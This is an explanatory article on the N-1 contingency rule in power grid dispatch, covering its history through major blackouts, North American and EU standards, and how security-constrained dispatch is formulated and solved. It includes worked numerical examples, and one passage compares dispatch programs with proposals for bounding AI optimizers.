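# The N-1 security rule in power grid dispatch: its history, cost and record, and what it offers for bounding AI optimizers

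## What is economic dispatch, and what does the N-1 rule add to it?

Economic dispatch is the choice of how much each power plant on a grid produces to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Grid operators make this choice by computer, typically hour by hour with finer adjustments in between. A schedule chosen only for cost can load one transmission line so heavily that the failure of a neighboring line would overload it. To guard against this, the N-1 rule requires operators to run the grid so that it would stay within its limits if any one component on a list they have drawn up suddenly failed. N is the number of components in service, so N-1 refers to the grid with one component lost.

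### Sharing demand among plants

Grids store little of the electricity they deliver, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below normal (60 cycles per second in North America, 50 in Europe). Large deviations can damage turbine blades. At very low frequencies, automatic equipment begins load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators schedule plants to follow demand through the day, and automatic controls correct the small mismatches that remain, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains.

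Many combinations of plant outputs would meet the same demand. Take two plants and a demand of 450 megawatts (MW). The figure that matters for each plant is its marginal cost, the cost of one more megawatt-hour (MWh), which is one megawatt sustained for an hour. Let it be 10 + 0.02P1 dollars at the first plant and 13 + 0.04P2 dollars at the second, where P1 and P2 are the outputs in MW. An even split puts both plants at 225 MW, where the first has a marginal cost of $14.50 and the second a marginal cost of $22. Moving one megawatt of output from the second plant to the first would save about $7.50 an hour, and customers would notice nothing. Each further move saves a little less, because the first plant's marginal cost climbs while the second's falls. The savings run out when the two are equal:

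10 + 0.02P1 = 13 + 0.04(450 − P1)

The solution is P1 = 350 MW, which leaves 100 MW for the second plant. Both plants then have a marginal cost of $17. Adding up the marginal costs from zero output gives a running cost of $6,225 an hour, compared with about $6,694 for the even split.

By the same reasoning, any number of running plants share the load at least cost when their marginal costs are equal, except for plants already at their maximum or minimum output. The straight-line marginal costs in the example are also close to textbook practice. Frank and Rebennack (2016), in *An introduction to optimal power flow*, describe a plant's operating cost as typically a quadratic function of its output, which means its marginal cost rises in a straight line.

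### What the network allows

The two-plant calculation leaves out the transmission lines. Whatever route the buyer and seller agree on, power spreads over every path between the generators and the customers. It divides in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current. If two paths connect a plant to a city and one has twice the impedance of the other, the path with the higher impedance carries a third of the power. A sale between two companies can therefore load the lines of a third company that has no part in the deal.

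Operators control the flow on a line mainly by changing how much power each plant produces, so limits on lines also limit dispatch. Devices that steer alternating current exist, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged them too expensive for general use.

The most familiar of these limits is thermal. Current heats a line, the metal expands, and the line sags. If it sags too close to a tree, the current can jump the gap. Lines commonly have one rating for normal conditions and a higher emergency rating that applies for a short, stated time. Voltage has both a lower and an upper limit. When it is too low, motors run poorly and the voltage may begin to collapse uncontrollably, and when it is too high, it can break through insulation.

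Stability requires generators to turn in step. Balu, Bertram and colleagues point out in *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* that the North American grids work only because many thousands of large generating units do this almost perfectly, even as their output follows demand up and down. A short circuit or the loss of a large plant can knock some of them out of step within a few cycles (a cycle is a sixtieth of a second). Engineers study such events in advance and express the stability limit as a maximum transfer of power over particular lines. A dispatch calculation can then include it in much the same way as a thermal limit.

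### Relays and cascades

When a line hits a tree, protective relays switch it off without an operator's involvement. These devices measure current and voltage, and when the readings indicate a fault, they open circuit breakers to isolate the equipment, often in less than a tenth of a second. The line survives, but the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines, in proportions determined by impedance.

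A common type, the impedance relay, divides voltage by current. A short circuit raises current and lowers voltage, so the ratio falls, and the relay trips the line if the ratio stays low for long enough. Each relay covers three zones. The first includes most of the line, and the relay acts on a fault there without delay. The second extends slightly past the far end and has a brief delay. The third extends well beyond the line as a backup in case other protection fails, and its delay is normally one or two seconds. However, a very heavy load on a grid with sagging voltage gives the same low ratio as a distant short circuit, so a relay can disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it.

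If this happens often enough, it produces a cascade. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America, defines a cascade as an uncontrolled, successive loss of grid elements that an incident at any location can trigger. The blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected an area with about 50 million people, shows how fast a cascade can spread. At 16:05:57 a high-voltage line in Ohio, Sammis-Star, tripped with no fault on it. Its load was above the emergency rating and the voltage was low, so the relay tripped the line, as designed. In the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines tripped through the third zone of their relays, or through second-zone settings that worked the same way. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were off, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

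The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force attributed much of that speed to the relays, although its investigators did not think the relays caused the blackout. An overloaded line may stay in service for some time if no relay trips it. Another Ohio line carrying 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating that afternoon took 20 minutes to trip. The investigators thought that if the other lines had stayed in service in the same way, the overloads might have lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognize the problem and shed load. They acknowledged that no model could predict the delay exactly, because it depends on wind and on the clearance under every span of wire.

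The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 left even less time. It was a different kind of event, in which voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one group after another. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had all opened. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed some of the excess voltage, but staff switched it by hand, which took too long to connect all of it.

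### The safeguard that has to be there first

Operators cannot diagnose a failure, agree on a remedy and carry it out in 24 seconds. Automatic defenses such as load shedding help and sometimes stop a cascade partway, but the N-1 criterion offers more dependable protection by requiring a dispatch that already leaves enough spare capacity to withstand the failure.

A contingency is the sudden, unplanned loss of a grid component. Under the N-1 criterion in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which binds grid operators across the EU, the elements still in operation after a contingency must be able to accommodate the new situation without breaking the grid's security limits. The North American wording of 2004 referred to the worst single contingency and required the remaining equipment to stay generally within its emergency ratings and stability limits. The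 worst loss for one line may be harmless to another, so operators keep a list of contingencies and simulate each one by computer. European operators must repeat this analysis at least every 15 minutes.

The two plants from earlier can show how the criterion changes a dispatch. Suppose the first plant is outside a city, the second is inside it, and two identical lines carry power into the city. Each line can carry 250 MW continuously and 300 MW in an emergency. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the loss of a plant, which reserve generation would have to cover. The least-cost schedule sends 350 MW into the city, with 175 MW on each line, so neither is close to its limit. If one line trips, the whole 350 MW shifts to the other, which is then 50 MW over its emergency rating and may soon trip too.

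To comply with N-1, the operator has to hold the first plant to 300 MW from the start and run the second at 150 MW. Their marginal costs are now $16 and $19, and the operator can't equalize them without breaking the N-1 limit. The total cost is $6,300 an hour, which is $75 more than the minimum. The city pays this extra amount in every hour that no line fails.

A single contingency can involve more than one piece of equipment. One lightning strike may disable two lines on the same towers, for example, and the European regulation calls simultaneous losses with a common cause "exceptional contingencies." An operator must add such an event to its contingency list when weather or operating conditions make it much more probable, or when its impact would be high. A few areas, such as some densely populated cities, guard against the loss of any two components at once, a standard called N-2.

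After a real failure, the operator applies the test again to the weakened grid. The worst possible loss is now a different one, and the operator must adjust the dispatch until the grid could survive it too. NERC's policy at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed at most 30 minutes for this, while the European Commission's regulation requires it as soon as possible. The grid may be unable to survive a second failure during the adjustment, so the regulation suspends the N-1 rule while operators prepare and carry out remedial actions. It also suspends the rule during switching and, unless a member state decides otherwise, does not require compliance where the consequences of a failure would stay local.

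### Security is not the same as having enough plants

Engineers divide reliability into adequacy, which is having enough generation and lines to supply demand, and security, which is the ability to withstand sudden disturbances. In the example, the city had adequate supply under both schedules, but only the second was secure. A grid can also be secure without being adequate. On an evening of extreme demand, an operator may run out of generation and disconnect some customers in an orderly way to keep the grid secure for everyone else.

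Adequacy is largely a matter for planners working years ahead. Security changes by the hour because some equipment is nearly always out for maintenance or repair, and Balu and colleagues insist that even the most reliable grid will have periods of severe insecurity. In 1992 they noted that "security" in practice had come to mean surviving any one of a preselected list of credible disturbances. They called this a sometimes misleading label that rests on an arbitrary classification, and preferred to think of insecurity as a level of risk. Passing the N-1 test means only that no failure on the list would push the modeled grid past its limits. The test doesn't give the probability of a blackout or cover failures that aren't on the list.

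Even so, operators have relied on such tests since the years after the great Northeast blackout of 1965, and this long record makes the grid interesting to people who study AI. A dispatch program is a strong optimizer with a narrow goal. It searches for the lowest-cost way to run a whole fleet of plants, and the cost figure in the classic problem contains no term for avoiding a blackout. Protection comes from separate limits that engineers set and regulators require. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI have a similar structure, in which a checker would have to prove that a system's behavior satisfies a stated safety requirement. Such an arrangement depends heavily on accurate limits. In the city example, the cheapest permitted schedule put the first plant at exactly 300 MW, the most that the emergency rating would allow, so if that rating had been too high, there would have been no margin to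 absorb the mistake.

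## How did operators come to put security limits on least-cost dispatch?

For roughly the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, planners rather than operators kept the grid secure. They built enough lines and plants for it to withstand a major disturbance, so operators could think mostly about cost. As Balu and colleagues recount, operators then made two main security checks. They made sure that running plants had enough spare capacity, or spinning reserve, to cover the loss of a generator or an error in the demand forecast. Before a line came out of service for maintenance, they also checked the effect on the rest of the grid. They adjusted voltages when they had time.

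A grid built this way could withstand far more than one failure. In 1974 five major tornadoes struck the territory of American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility in the Midwest and Appalachia, at once. AEP lost eleven lines at 345 kilovolts, one at 500 and two at 765, along with three major switching stations, but its customers kept their power.

But a line that sits half empty on an ordinary day costs as much to build as a busy one, and by 1992 Balu and colleagues considered relying on such spare capacity no longer affordable. The oil embargo of the 1970s had changed which fuels were cheap, so power traveled farther, along routes that engineers had not designed for it. Inflation and environmental objections held back new lines. Operators therefore had to use the daily schedule to provide some of the protection that planners no longer built into the grid.

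### Single failures in the planning office

Designing for the loss of a component is older than the 1965 blackout. Casazza (1993), in *The Development of Electric Power Transmission*, recalls that by the early 1950s his employer, the New Jersey utility Public Service Electric & Gas, saw a need for written planning criteria. These listed the outages that each part of the system had to withstand while still giving adequate service. Transmission lines, for example, had to withstand the loss of generators. Only top management could grant engineers an exception. Some criteria came from calculation and others from experience, including how the public and politicians had reacted to past interruptions.

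The Federal Power Commission (1965), then the U.S. electricity regulator, described much the same practice in its report to President Johnson on that year's blackout. Planners simulated a future grid on a computer, tested it with equipment out of service, and then added less likely but still credible incidents. So by 1965 at least some utilities had been planning for listed failures for a decade or more.

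But these studies tested a future grid rather than the one an operator faced on a particular evening, with some equipment out and some lines carrying more power than usual. Companies also chose different lists of failures to plan for. Casazza mentions one that planned for a short circuit on all three phases of a line together with a failed relay or breaker. Others planned only for a fault on a single phase, with every protective device working. Once these companies connected their grids, the stricter one was exposed to failures that its neighbors had never prepared for.

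### November 9, 1965

The Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, sent power north toward Toronto over five 230-kilovolt lines. Each line had a primary relay and a backup. In 1956 a circuit breaker failed to open after a fault, and Ontario lost all of the plant's output. After reviewing its protection needs, the provincial utility, Ontario Hydro, broadened the backup protection in January 1963 so that it would also detect faults beyond the next switching point. That required setting the backup relays to trip at about 375 MW, well below what the lines could carry.

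In 1963 the lines carried much less than 375 MW, so the relay setting did not affect normal operation. It did by the autumn of 1965, when winter demand was building, breakdowns at a new steam plant had left Ontario short of generation, and imports from the United States had grown. Ontario Hydro told the Federal Power Commission that its operating staff did not know the relays would act at 375 MW.

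Shortly after 5:16 p.m. the average flow on one of the lines had reached 356 MW. A normal fluctuation then raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line even though nothing was wrong with it. Its power moved to the other four lines, which exceeded their own settings and tripped one after another. All five lines were disconnected in about two and a half seconds.

If all five lines had carried 356 MW, or 1,780 MW together, losing one would have put 445 MW on each of the other four, 70 MW above the 375 MW setting. Four lines could carry at most 4 × 375 = 1,500 MW without tripping, so to be safe against the loss of any one line, the operator would have had to limit the total on all five to 1,500 MW, or 300 MW a line.

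The actual flows were probably less even. According to the commission, about 1,500 MW had been serving the Toronto area, which suggests that the other four lines carried less than the first and that the group as a whole was close to the N-1 maximum, with no margin for uneven sharing. But the operators could not have calculated this because they did not have the 375 MW figure. If they had used the lines' own capacity, which was considerably higher, the same flows might well have passed the N-1 test.

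The power that had been flowing north reversed and surged into New York State, where the main transmission lines could not carry it. Within four seconds the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands. About 30 million people lost power, some for more than half a day.

New York City and most of New England still had power at that point, and their operators had spinning reserve, the protection that the older approach relied on. The islanded area to the east was short of about 1,100 MW and had about 1,650 MW of reserve, which was more than enough on paper. But most of it was in steam plants, which need time to burn more fuel and raise more steam. Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), New York City's utility, had about 350 MW of its reserve in a single large unit, which added only 110 MW before the system failed. Falling frequency also slowed the pumps that the steam plants depended on, which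 reduced the plants' output. Roughly 12 minutes after the first relay acted, most of southern New York and lower New England was dark.

The St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant in northern New York stayed in service because engineers had planned for the loss of the lines to Canada. When the plant's connections failed, automatic equipment shut down five of its 16 generators, and the rest kept supplying the aluminum works and other large customers nearby. At Niagara, nobody had anticipated losing all five northbound lines at once, and the Beck generators had no equivalent shutdown scheme.

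This contrast led the Federal Power Commission to recommend that utilities repeat their stability studies with harsher assumptions about which incidents were credible, and check relay settings often as conditions changed. It also wanted security to have "heavy weighting" wherever it conflicted with economy. It described a well-coordinated grid as one that would run for maximum economy consistent with a standard of reliable service, which is close to describing security-constrained dispatch. But the commission could not require this, because the law gave it no specific responsibility for reliability. It told the president that new legislation was under active consideration.

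### Dy Liacco's three states

The method for turning that aim into a control-room task was already under development. In 1964, the year before the blackout, the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company approved a research project on automating its transmission system. (The company later became part of FirstEnergy, on whose lines the 2003 blackout began.) The project's best-known product, Dy Liacco (1967), in *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, divides the operation of a grid into states, each with its own objective:

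- In the preventive state, all customers have power at normal frequency and voltage. The aim is to continue like this indefinitely, at minimum cost.
- In the emergency state, equipment is above its emergency rating, voltage or frequency is falling too far, or generators are losing step with each other. Cost becomes secondary. The aim is to relieve the problem while still serving as much demand as possible.
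- In the restorative state, some customers have lost supply, and the aim is to reconnect all of them safely in the shortest time.

Most engineers called the first state "normal," but Dy Liacco preferred "preventive" because it stressed the security side of ordinary operation. Operators in this state minimize cost within limits on thermal loading, voltage, stability and reliability. They must also consider whether the next fault would overload a line, push voltage too low, destabilize the generators or cut off customers. If it would, they change the schedule in advance.

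Dy Liacco concentrated on the next failure because he thought emergencies usually came when one more failure was added to two or more existing abnormal conditions, such as a line out for repair or a plant out of service. In his view, a single failure on a well-designed grid in its normal state never caused an emergency, and two seldom did. If operators could keep abnormal conditions from accumulating, they could in theory eliminate emergencies, which is why the task belongs to the control room.

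The scheme also makes the trade-off between security and cost explicit. Dy Liacco expected that some preventive actions would be too expensive and that some events would not be foreseen, so emergency control would handle the disturbances that were not prevented. Twenty-five years later, Balu and colleagues wrote that the industry had accepted active security control in exchange for not building the very robust grids of the past. They thought this did not have to make supply less reliable. But it gave operators more responsibility, and they warned that the grid would become less secure if operators were not given suitable training and tools.

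A rule about the next failure treats a likely loss and a very unlikely one alike. Dy Liacco considered using probabilities but decided against relying on them alone, because there were too many combinations of events to calculate. The available methods also left out the laws that govern how current flows, so they could show a path as available even if it could not carry the power. He expected more from the experience of operators, who knew which patterns were dangerous.

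Ease of calculation is still an advantage of the N-1 rule, and *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion under Line Outage* (2026) gives it as the reason for the rule's wide use. A second advantage was probably that companies that had to agree on a common rule could argue about a list of failures far more easily than about a probability of blackout.

### Voluntary standards

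In comments published with Dy Liacco's paper, the consulting engineer John Linders said he liked the ideas but could not see who would carry them out. He wrote that planners left control problems to others, substation engineers cared about individual components, and relay engineers cared about clearing faults. He added that after the blackout, few people had been quick to take responsibility for even the load-shedding part of the federal recommendations.

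The same question arose between companies. Congress considered a reliability bill in 1967 but did not pass it, and in June 1968 the utilities set up their own body, the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC). Its criteria were voluntary. NERC's regional councils wrote the detailed versions, and utilities followed them because neighboring utilities expected it.

Casazza, who served on several of the committees, remembered the work as slow. Managers disagreed about how much to spend on reliability, and it took years to settle each region's criteria, which specified which contingencies to plan for and how much interruption was acceptable after each. It was hard even to agree on a common way to measure how much power one region could send to another. The first person assigned to this made almost no progress in a year. Casazza took over and secured an agreement he called "far less than perfect,"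 which NERC published in 1973. Most regions later dropped the part about power sent through one region to another, arguing that no company had a duty to carry it. Casazza thought this was an important mistake, given the large long-distance transfers that came after the oil embargo.

Companies stayed with this process partly because interconnection was worth so much to them. Casazza estimated that ties between regions and the coordination that went with them saved about $20 billion in 1989, mostly because companies needed to build fewer plants. In return, each company sometimes had to put the region's needs ahead of its own.

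The voluntary system had its first major failure on July 13, 1977, when lightning disabled two 345-kilovolt lines on the same towers north of New York City. Con Edison's operators had about an hour to respond as more lines failed, but they did not shed enough load in time. The resulting citywide blackout affected about nine million people.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced the Federal Power Commission that same year. Its staff collected the investigating bodies' recommendations and listed Con Edison's response to each. One lesson concerned the contingency list. When thunderstorms approach, New York's operators now run certain lines toward the city as though the first failure had already happened. National law changed much less. A 1978 act let the Department of Energy recommend reliability standards to the industry but not impose them.

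### Why voluntary standards gave way to law

Competition weakened the arrangement more than any single blackout did. Companies with local monopolies could afford to help each other because regulators generally let them recover the cost from their customers. In April 1996 FERC ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to rival sellers. A company that held back a profitable transfer to protect its neighbors now risked losing business to a competitor. Balu and colleagues had warned in 1992 that independent power producers and open access would erode security margins.

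Two large failures in the western United States followed that summer. On July 2, about two million customers lost power after a line sagged into a tree and a relay wrongly tripped a second line. On August 10, about 7.5 million lost power. Before the August failure, operators had unknowingly been running the grid in a condition where the loss of one line would start a cascade, which breached the N-1 criterion in the western utilities' rulebook. They had not studied that day's combination of flows and outages.

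Western utilities responded with contracts that penalized violations of some of their most important criteria. In 1998, an expert panel appointed by the energy secretary recommended that Congress make standards mandatory nationwide, which NERC also wanted. Bills to do this failed for several years, until the 2003 blackout prompted Congress to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed N-1 among seven concepts underlying NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make standards enforceable, with penalties for violations.

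The Energy Policy Act of 2005 called for an independent organization to write reliability standards and for FERC to approve them or send them back. FERC gave the role to NERC in 2006. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, nearly 42 years after the relay tripped at Niagara. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Europe's grid security rules began as custom, then became binding by contract and later by law. Western European operators had coordinated through a common association since 1951 and built their first cross-border lines mainly to help each other in emergencies. Electricity traders later used the same lines. After the 2003 blackouts, the International Energy Agency (IEA) argued that governments needed to clarify who was responsible for transmission security and enforce the rules better, especially on grids that span several operators' areas.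 In 2005 the continental operators signed an agreement that made their operating handbook, including the N-1 rule, contractually binding. Pressure for legally binding rules grew after a disturbance split the continental grid in November 2006. EU legislation of 2009 provided for such rules, and the European Commission adopted its operating regulation in August 2017.

### Who decides which failures count

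Current rules in Europe and North America share the idea that the grid should survive the loss of one component, but they leave much to the judgment of the people who apply them. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) notes that interpretations of N-1 differ slightly between control areas (each the part of the grid that one operator runs).

In North America, the choice of which failures to guard against lies mainly with reliability coordinators, which each oversee the grid across a wide area. NERC's standard FAC-011 requires each coordinator to have a written method for setting operating limits. Under FAC-011-4, the version that took effect in April 2024, the method must cover at least these single contingencies: the loss of any generator, transmission circuit, transformer or shunt device (equipment that helps control voltage), or of one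 pole of a direct-current link. The coordinator may add other events, including multiple failures.

After any loss on the minimum list, flows must stay within emergency ratings, and operators must be able to reduce them within the time those ratings allow. Voltages must stay within emergency limits, and the grid must remain stable. For events that a coordinator adds, the grid only has to avoid instability, cascading and uncontrolled separation, so some overloads are acceptable. Operators may count on planned manual load shedding only after they have used every other adjustment.

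In the EU, each national or regional transmission operator draws up its own list of failures to plan for. The list must include the loss of any single element that could endanger the operator's area, even if a neighbor owns that element. To decide which common-cause failures to add, operators follow a shared method that the EU's agency for energy regulators approved in 2019. The list excludes unrelated failures that happen at the same time.

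Planners face a longer list than operators do. NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, covers grids that are still years away, and CAISO's *Contingency Category Comparison*, from California's grid operator, sets out the categories in an earlier version of it. Besides ordinary single losses, planners must test:

- a single event that may disable several elements, such as a fault on a busbar, the conductor where lines meet in a substation;
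- the loss of a generator, followed by adjustments and then another single loss, with no load shedding allowed;
- two overlapping losses that do not involve a generator;
- a fault combined with a breaker that sticks or a relay that fails and has no backup;
- the loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current link.

TPL-001-5.1, which took effect in July 2023, keeps these categories and widens the relay category to cover other parts of the protection system that lack a backup. It allows plans to rely on disconnecting customers for some of the double failures. A double failure can appear in a planner's studies but not on the list that an operator checks in real time, and the reliability coordinator decides whether to add it.

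### How soon the grid must be secure again

NERC's operating standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, compared with every 15 minutes in the EU. If the assessment finds that a limit is exceeded, or would be after a listed contingency, the operator must start carrying out a prepared plan. For most limits the standard sets no single deadline, and the time allowed depends on the equipment. If a line's emergency rating is good for 15 minutes, the operator has to be able to cut the flow within 15 minutes of the failure. A stricter rule covers limits whose violation could lead to a cascade over a wide area. Operators may exceed each of these only for a set time, which can't be longer than 30 minutes.

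The EU regulation sets no equivalent time limit for restoring N-1 security after a line fails, which leaves more to the operator's judgment and makes a slow response harder to penalize.

Generation has separate rules because losing a plant affects the balance of the whole grid. Under NERC's reserve standard, BAL-002, the organization that balances an area must plan to have enough reserve to replace its largest single loss. After a large loss, it has 15 minutes to bring the area back into balance, then another 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve. Continental Europe's operators prepare for a bigger event, together holding enough fast reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. They also aim to return frequency to normal within 15 minutes.

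## How is the rule written into the optimization and solved in a control room?

Engineers write the N-1 rule into a dispatch program as a long list of inequalities. Each one caps the flow that a particular line would carry if a particular component failed. The program then searches for the cheapest set of plant outputs that satisfies them all.

The method took about 25 years to develop. Petra and Aravena (2021), in *Solving realistic security-constrained optimal power flow problems*, trace it to J. Carpentier of France, who combined economic dispatch with equations for the network in 1962. Engineers feared that simpler dispatch methods were overlooking overloaded lines. Alsac and Stott added limits for the grid after an outage in 1974, and Monticelli, Pereira and Granville published a version that also plans the operator's response in 1987. Carpentier had by then justified the effort by estimating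 that a three-hour national blackout in France in the 1970s had cost the country at least as much as economic dispatch would save in 50 years.

### The preventive problem

In its usual linear form, the problem is to minimize the total cost

C_1(P_1) + C_2(P_2) + … + C_n(P_n)

subject to these conditions:

- P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n = L
- Pmin_i ≤ P_i ≤ Pmax_i, for every plant i
- −F_l ≤ f_l ≤ F_l, for every line l in the intact grid
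- −E_l ≤ f_l + D_lk × f_k ≤ E_l, for every listed outage k and every line l that remains

Here n is the number of plants, P_i is the output of plant i in megawatts, and C_i(P_i) is the hourly cost of that output. L is total demand, and Pmin_i and Pmax_i are the plant's lowest and highest possible outputs. The flow on line l is f_l, which is negative when power runs against the line's assigned positive direction. F_l is the line's normal limit, and E_l is its limit after an outage, which may be F_l or the emergency rating. The flow on line k before it fails is f_k, and D_lk is the outage distribution factor, the share of that flow that shifts to line l.

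The program can set only the plant outputs, which determine the flows. In organized U.S. markets, C_i reflects the plant owner's offer price, which may differ from the true running cost. The *Report on Security Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2006), by the Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region, describes this arrangement at two large operators: PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to the Chicago area, and its Midwestern neighbor MISO.

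A single set of plant outputs has to satisfy every condition, before any outage and after each one. This version is preventive because flows stay within limits after an outage without anyone changing a plant's output. Engineers treat the loss of a plant similarly, by dividing its missing output among the plants that would respond.

The full problem is very large. A grid with 10,000 lines and 5,000 listed outages has about 50 million pairs of an outage and a surviving line.

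### How power shifts when a line fails

The distribution factor comes from a simplified model of the grid. In this model, the flow on a line between nodes a and b is

f_l = (θ_a − θ_b) / x_l

A node is a point where lines, plants or customers connect. The phase angles θ_a and θ_b measure how far the voltage at each node is ahead of a common reference within each cycle, and x_l is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance at high voltage. The model is linear, so engineers can calculate the effects of separate power transfers and add them up.

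This gives a neat way to remove line k, which also runs between two nodes a and b. Leave the line in the model, but add an imaginary injection of T megawatts at a and take the same amount out at b. Some share of this transfer, h_kk, travels over line k itself, and another share, h_lk, travels over line l. The flow on line k becomes f_k + h_kk × T. Now choose T so that line k carries exactly the imaginary power:

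f_k + h_kk × T = T, so T = f_k / (1 − h_kk)

Line k then exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which behaves as though the line had gone. The transfer has meanwhile changed the flow on line l by h_lk × T, so the flow on l after the loss of k is

f_l + [h_lk / (1 − h_kk)] × f_k = f_l + D_lk × f_k

If line k is the only link between two parts of the grid, power has no other path between them, so h_kk equals 1 and the formula fails.

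The factors depend on how the grid is connected, not on how much power is flowing, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them until a line goes in or out of service. Balu and colleagues credit this shortcut with making it practical to check thermal limits during operation.

### A grid with three nodes

In a small example, plant A sells power at $20/MWh and plant B at $50/MWh, and all 300 MW of demand is at B. Power from A can reach B directly over line AB, or through a third node, C, over lines AC and CB. The three lines have equal reactance, and their limits are 200 MW for AB and 150 MW each for AC and CB. The contingency list includes the loss of each line but not the loss of a plant.

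The route through C has twice the reactance of the direct one, so it carries a third of the power. Without N-1, plant A supplies all 300 MW at a cost of $6,000 an hour, with 200 MW on AB and 100 MW on each of the other lines. AB is at its limit, but the limit is not a binding constraint, because plant A already supplies everything and a higher limit would save nothing.

Two-thirds of any transfer from A to B travels over AB and one-third over AC, so if AB fails, the distribution factor is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. All of the lost flow would move to AC, which would carry 100 + 1 × 200 = 300 MW, twice its limit. CB would also carry 300 MW.

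After this failure, all of plant A's output would flow through AC and CB. N-1 therefore limits plant A to 150 MW, and plant B has to supply the other 150 MW. The cost rises to 150 × $20 + 150 × $50 = $10,500 an hour. With all lines in service, AB carries 100 MW and the other lines 50 MW each, so no line is more than half full. Losing AC or CB would put all of plant A's output on AB, which can carry 200 MW, so those outages impose no further restriction.

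If AC and CB could each carry one more megawatt, plant A could replace one megawatt from plant B and save $30 an hour. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the limit. A dispatch program calculates a shadow price for every binding constraint along with the schedule.

### Planning the response in advance

The corrective version of the problem uses emergency ratings. Suppose AC and CB can each carry 180 MW for a short time, and plant B can raise its output by 30 MW within that time. The operator can then run plant A at 180 MW and plant B at 120 MW. If AB fails, AC and CB each carry 180 MW until plant B has raised its output by 30 MW and plant A has lowered its output by the same amount. This schedule costs $9,600 an hour, $900 less than the preventive one.

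| Schedule | Plant A | Plant B | Flow on AC and CB just after losing AB | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without N-1 | 300 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW | $6,000 |
| Preventive N-1 | 150 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW | $10,500 |
| Corrective N-1 | 180 MW | 120 MW | 180 MW | $9,600 |

The $900 figure is slightly generous because it includes no payment for keeping 30 MW ready at plant B. It also depends on plant B responding in time.

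In the general problem, the corrective version replaces the single post-outage condition with these:

- Right after outage k, the flow on each line must be within its short-term rating (180 MW in the example).
- Once the plants have responded, the flow must be within the lasting limit (150 MW).
- No plant may change its output by more than it can achieve in the time available.

The program now has to choose a response to each outage as well as the schedule, so the problem grows quickly. Benders decomposition splits it into a master problem, which produces a schedule, and a small problem for each outage, which tests whether the available responses would be enough. If they wouldn't, the test adds a condition to the master problem that rules out that schedule, and the master problem is solved again. Pereira and others solved the linear version this way in 1985. Monticelli, Pereira and Granville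 extended the technique to the nonlinear equations two years later, although Petra and Aravena point out that it can't guarantee an answer there.

Everyday practice is close to the 180 MW case. PJM's operating manual (2026) allows flows up to the emergency rating right after a failure, then gives operators 30 minutes to return to normal ratings and protect the grid against the next failure.

Some special equipment automatically relieves an overload after a failure. PJM can include this response in the simulation and accept a schedule that would otherwise fail the test. If a line is lost and the equipment then fails, PJM counts the two failures as a double contingency and does not adjust the schedule to guard against them. Corrective security can therefore save money, but it can also move a risk off the contingency list.

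### Estimating the state of the grid

Before testing any outage, a control room has to establish what the grid is doing now. Meters send in power flows, voltages and plant outputs, and circuit breakers signal whether they are open or closed. Software uses the breaker positions to work out how the grid is connected. A program called the state estimator then finds the set of voltages and phase angles that best fits the readings. It minimizes the sum, over all meters j, of

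(z_j − g_j(x))² / σ_j²

where z_j is the reading, x is a candidate set of voltages and angles, g_j(x) is what the meter ought to show if x were correct, and σ_j is the typical size of the meter's error.

In the three-node grid, for example, the lines have equal reactance, so the flow on AB must equal the sum of the flows on AC and CB. Suppose the meters read 198 MW on AB, 104 on AC and 97 on CB. The AB reading is 3 MW less than the sum of the other two. If all three meters are equally accurate, the best fit adjusts each reading by 1 MW, to 199, 103 and 96.

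If the AB meter had read 258 MW, the best fit would move every reading by 19 MW. Such a large correction shows that something is wrong, but operators need a fourth reading to tell which meter is at fault. If a meter at plant A reads 301 MW, it roughly agrees with the AC and CB meters, and the AB reading stands out as the bad one. Operators therefore want more measurements than the calculation needs.

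The estimator can also go wrong. Balu and colleagues warn that if a switch signals the wrong position, the program may discard a correct measurement because it conflicts with the program's mistaken picture of the grid. They also reported in 1992 that the planners' impedance figures used in the model could differ by up to 10 percent from those of the lines as built, and that the error might go unnoticed for years. Setting up an estimator was laborious partly because it exposed so many such errors.

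FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid*, an undated trade report on an earlier upgrade, describes a 45,000-node model that estimated the state of the grid from minute to minute using nearly 47,000 incoming data points.

Line limits need updating too, since a line can carry more in cold weather than in hot. PJM uses tables of ratings for different air temperatures, by day and by night, and some line owners send continuous ratings based on sensors. If PJM and an owner disagree about a rating, operators use the lower one until they settle the matter.

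### Finding the outages that matter

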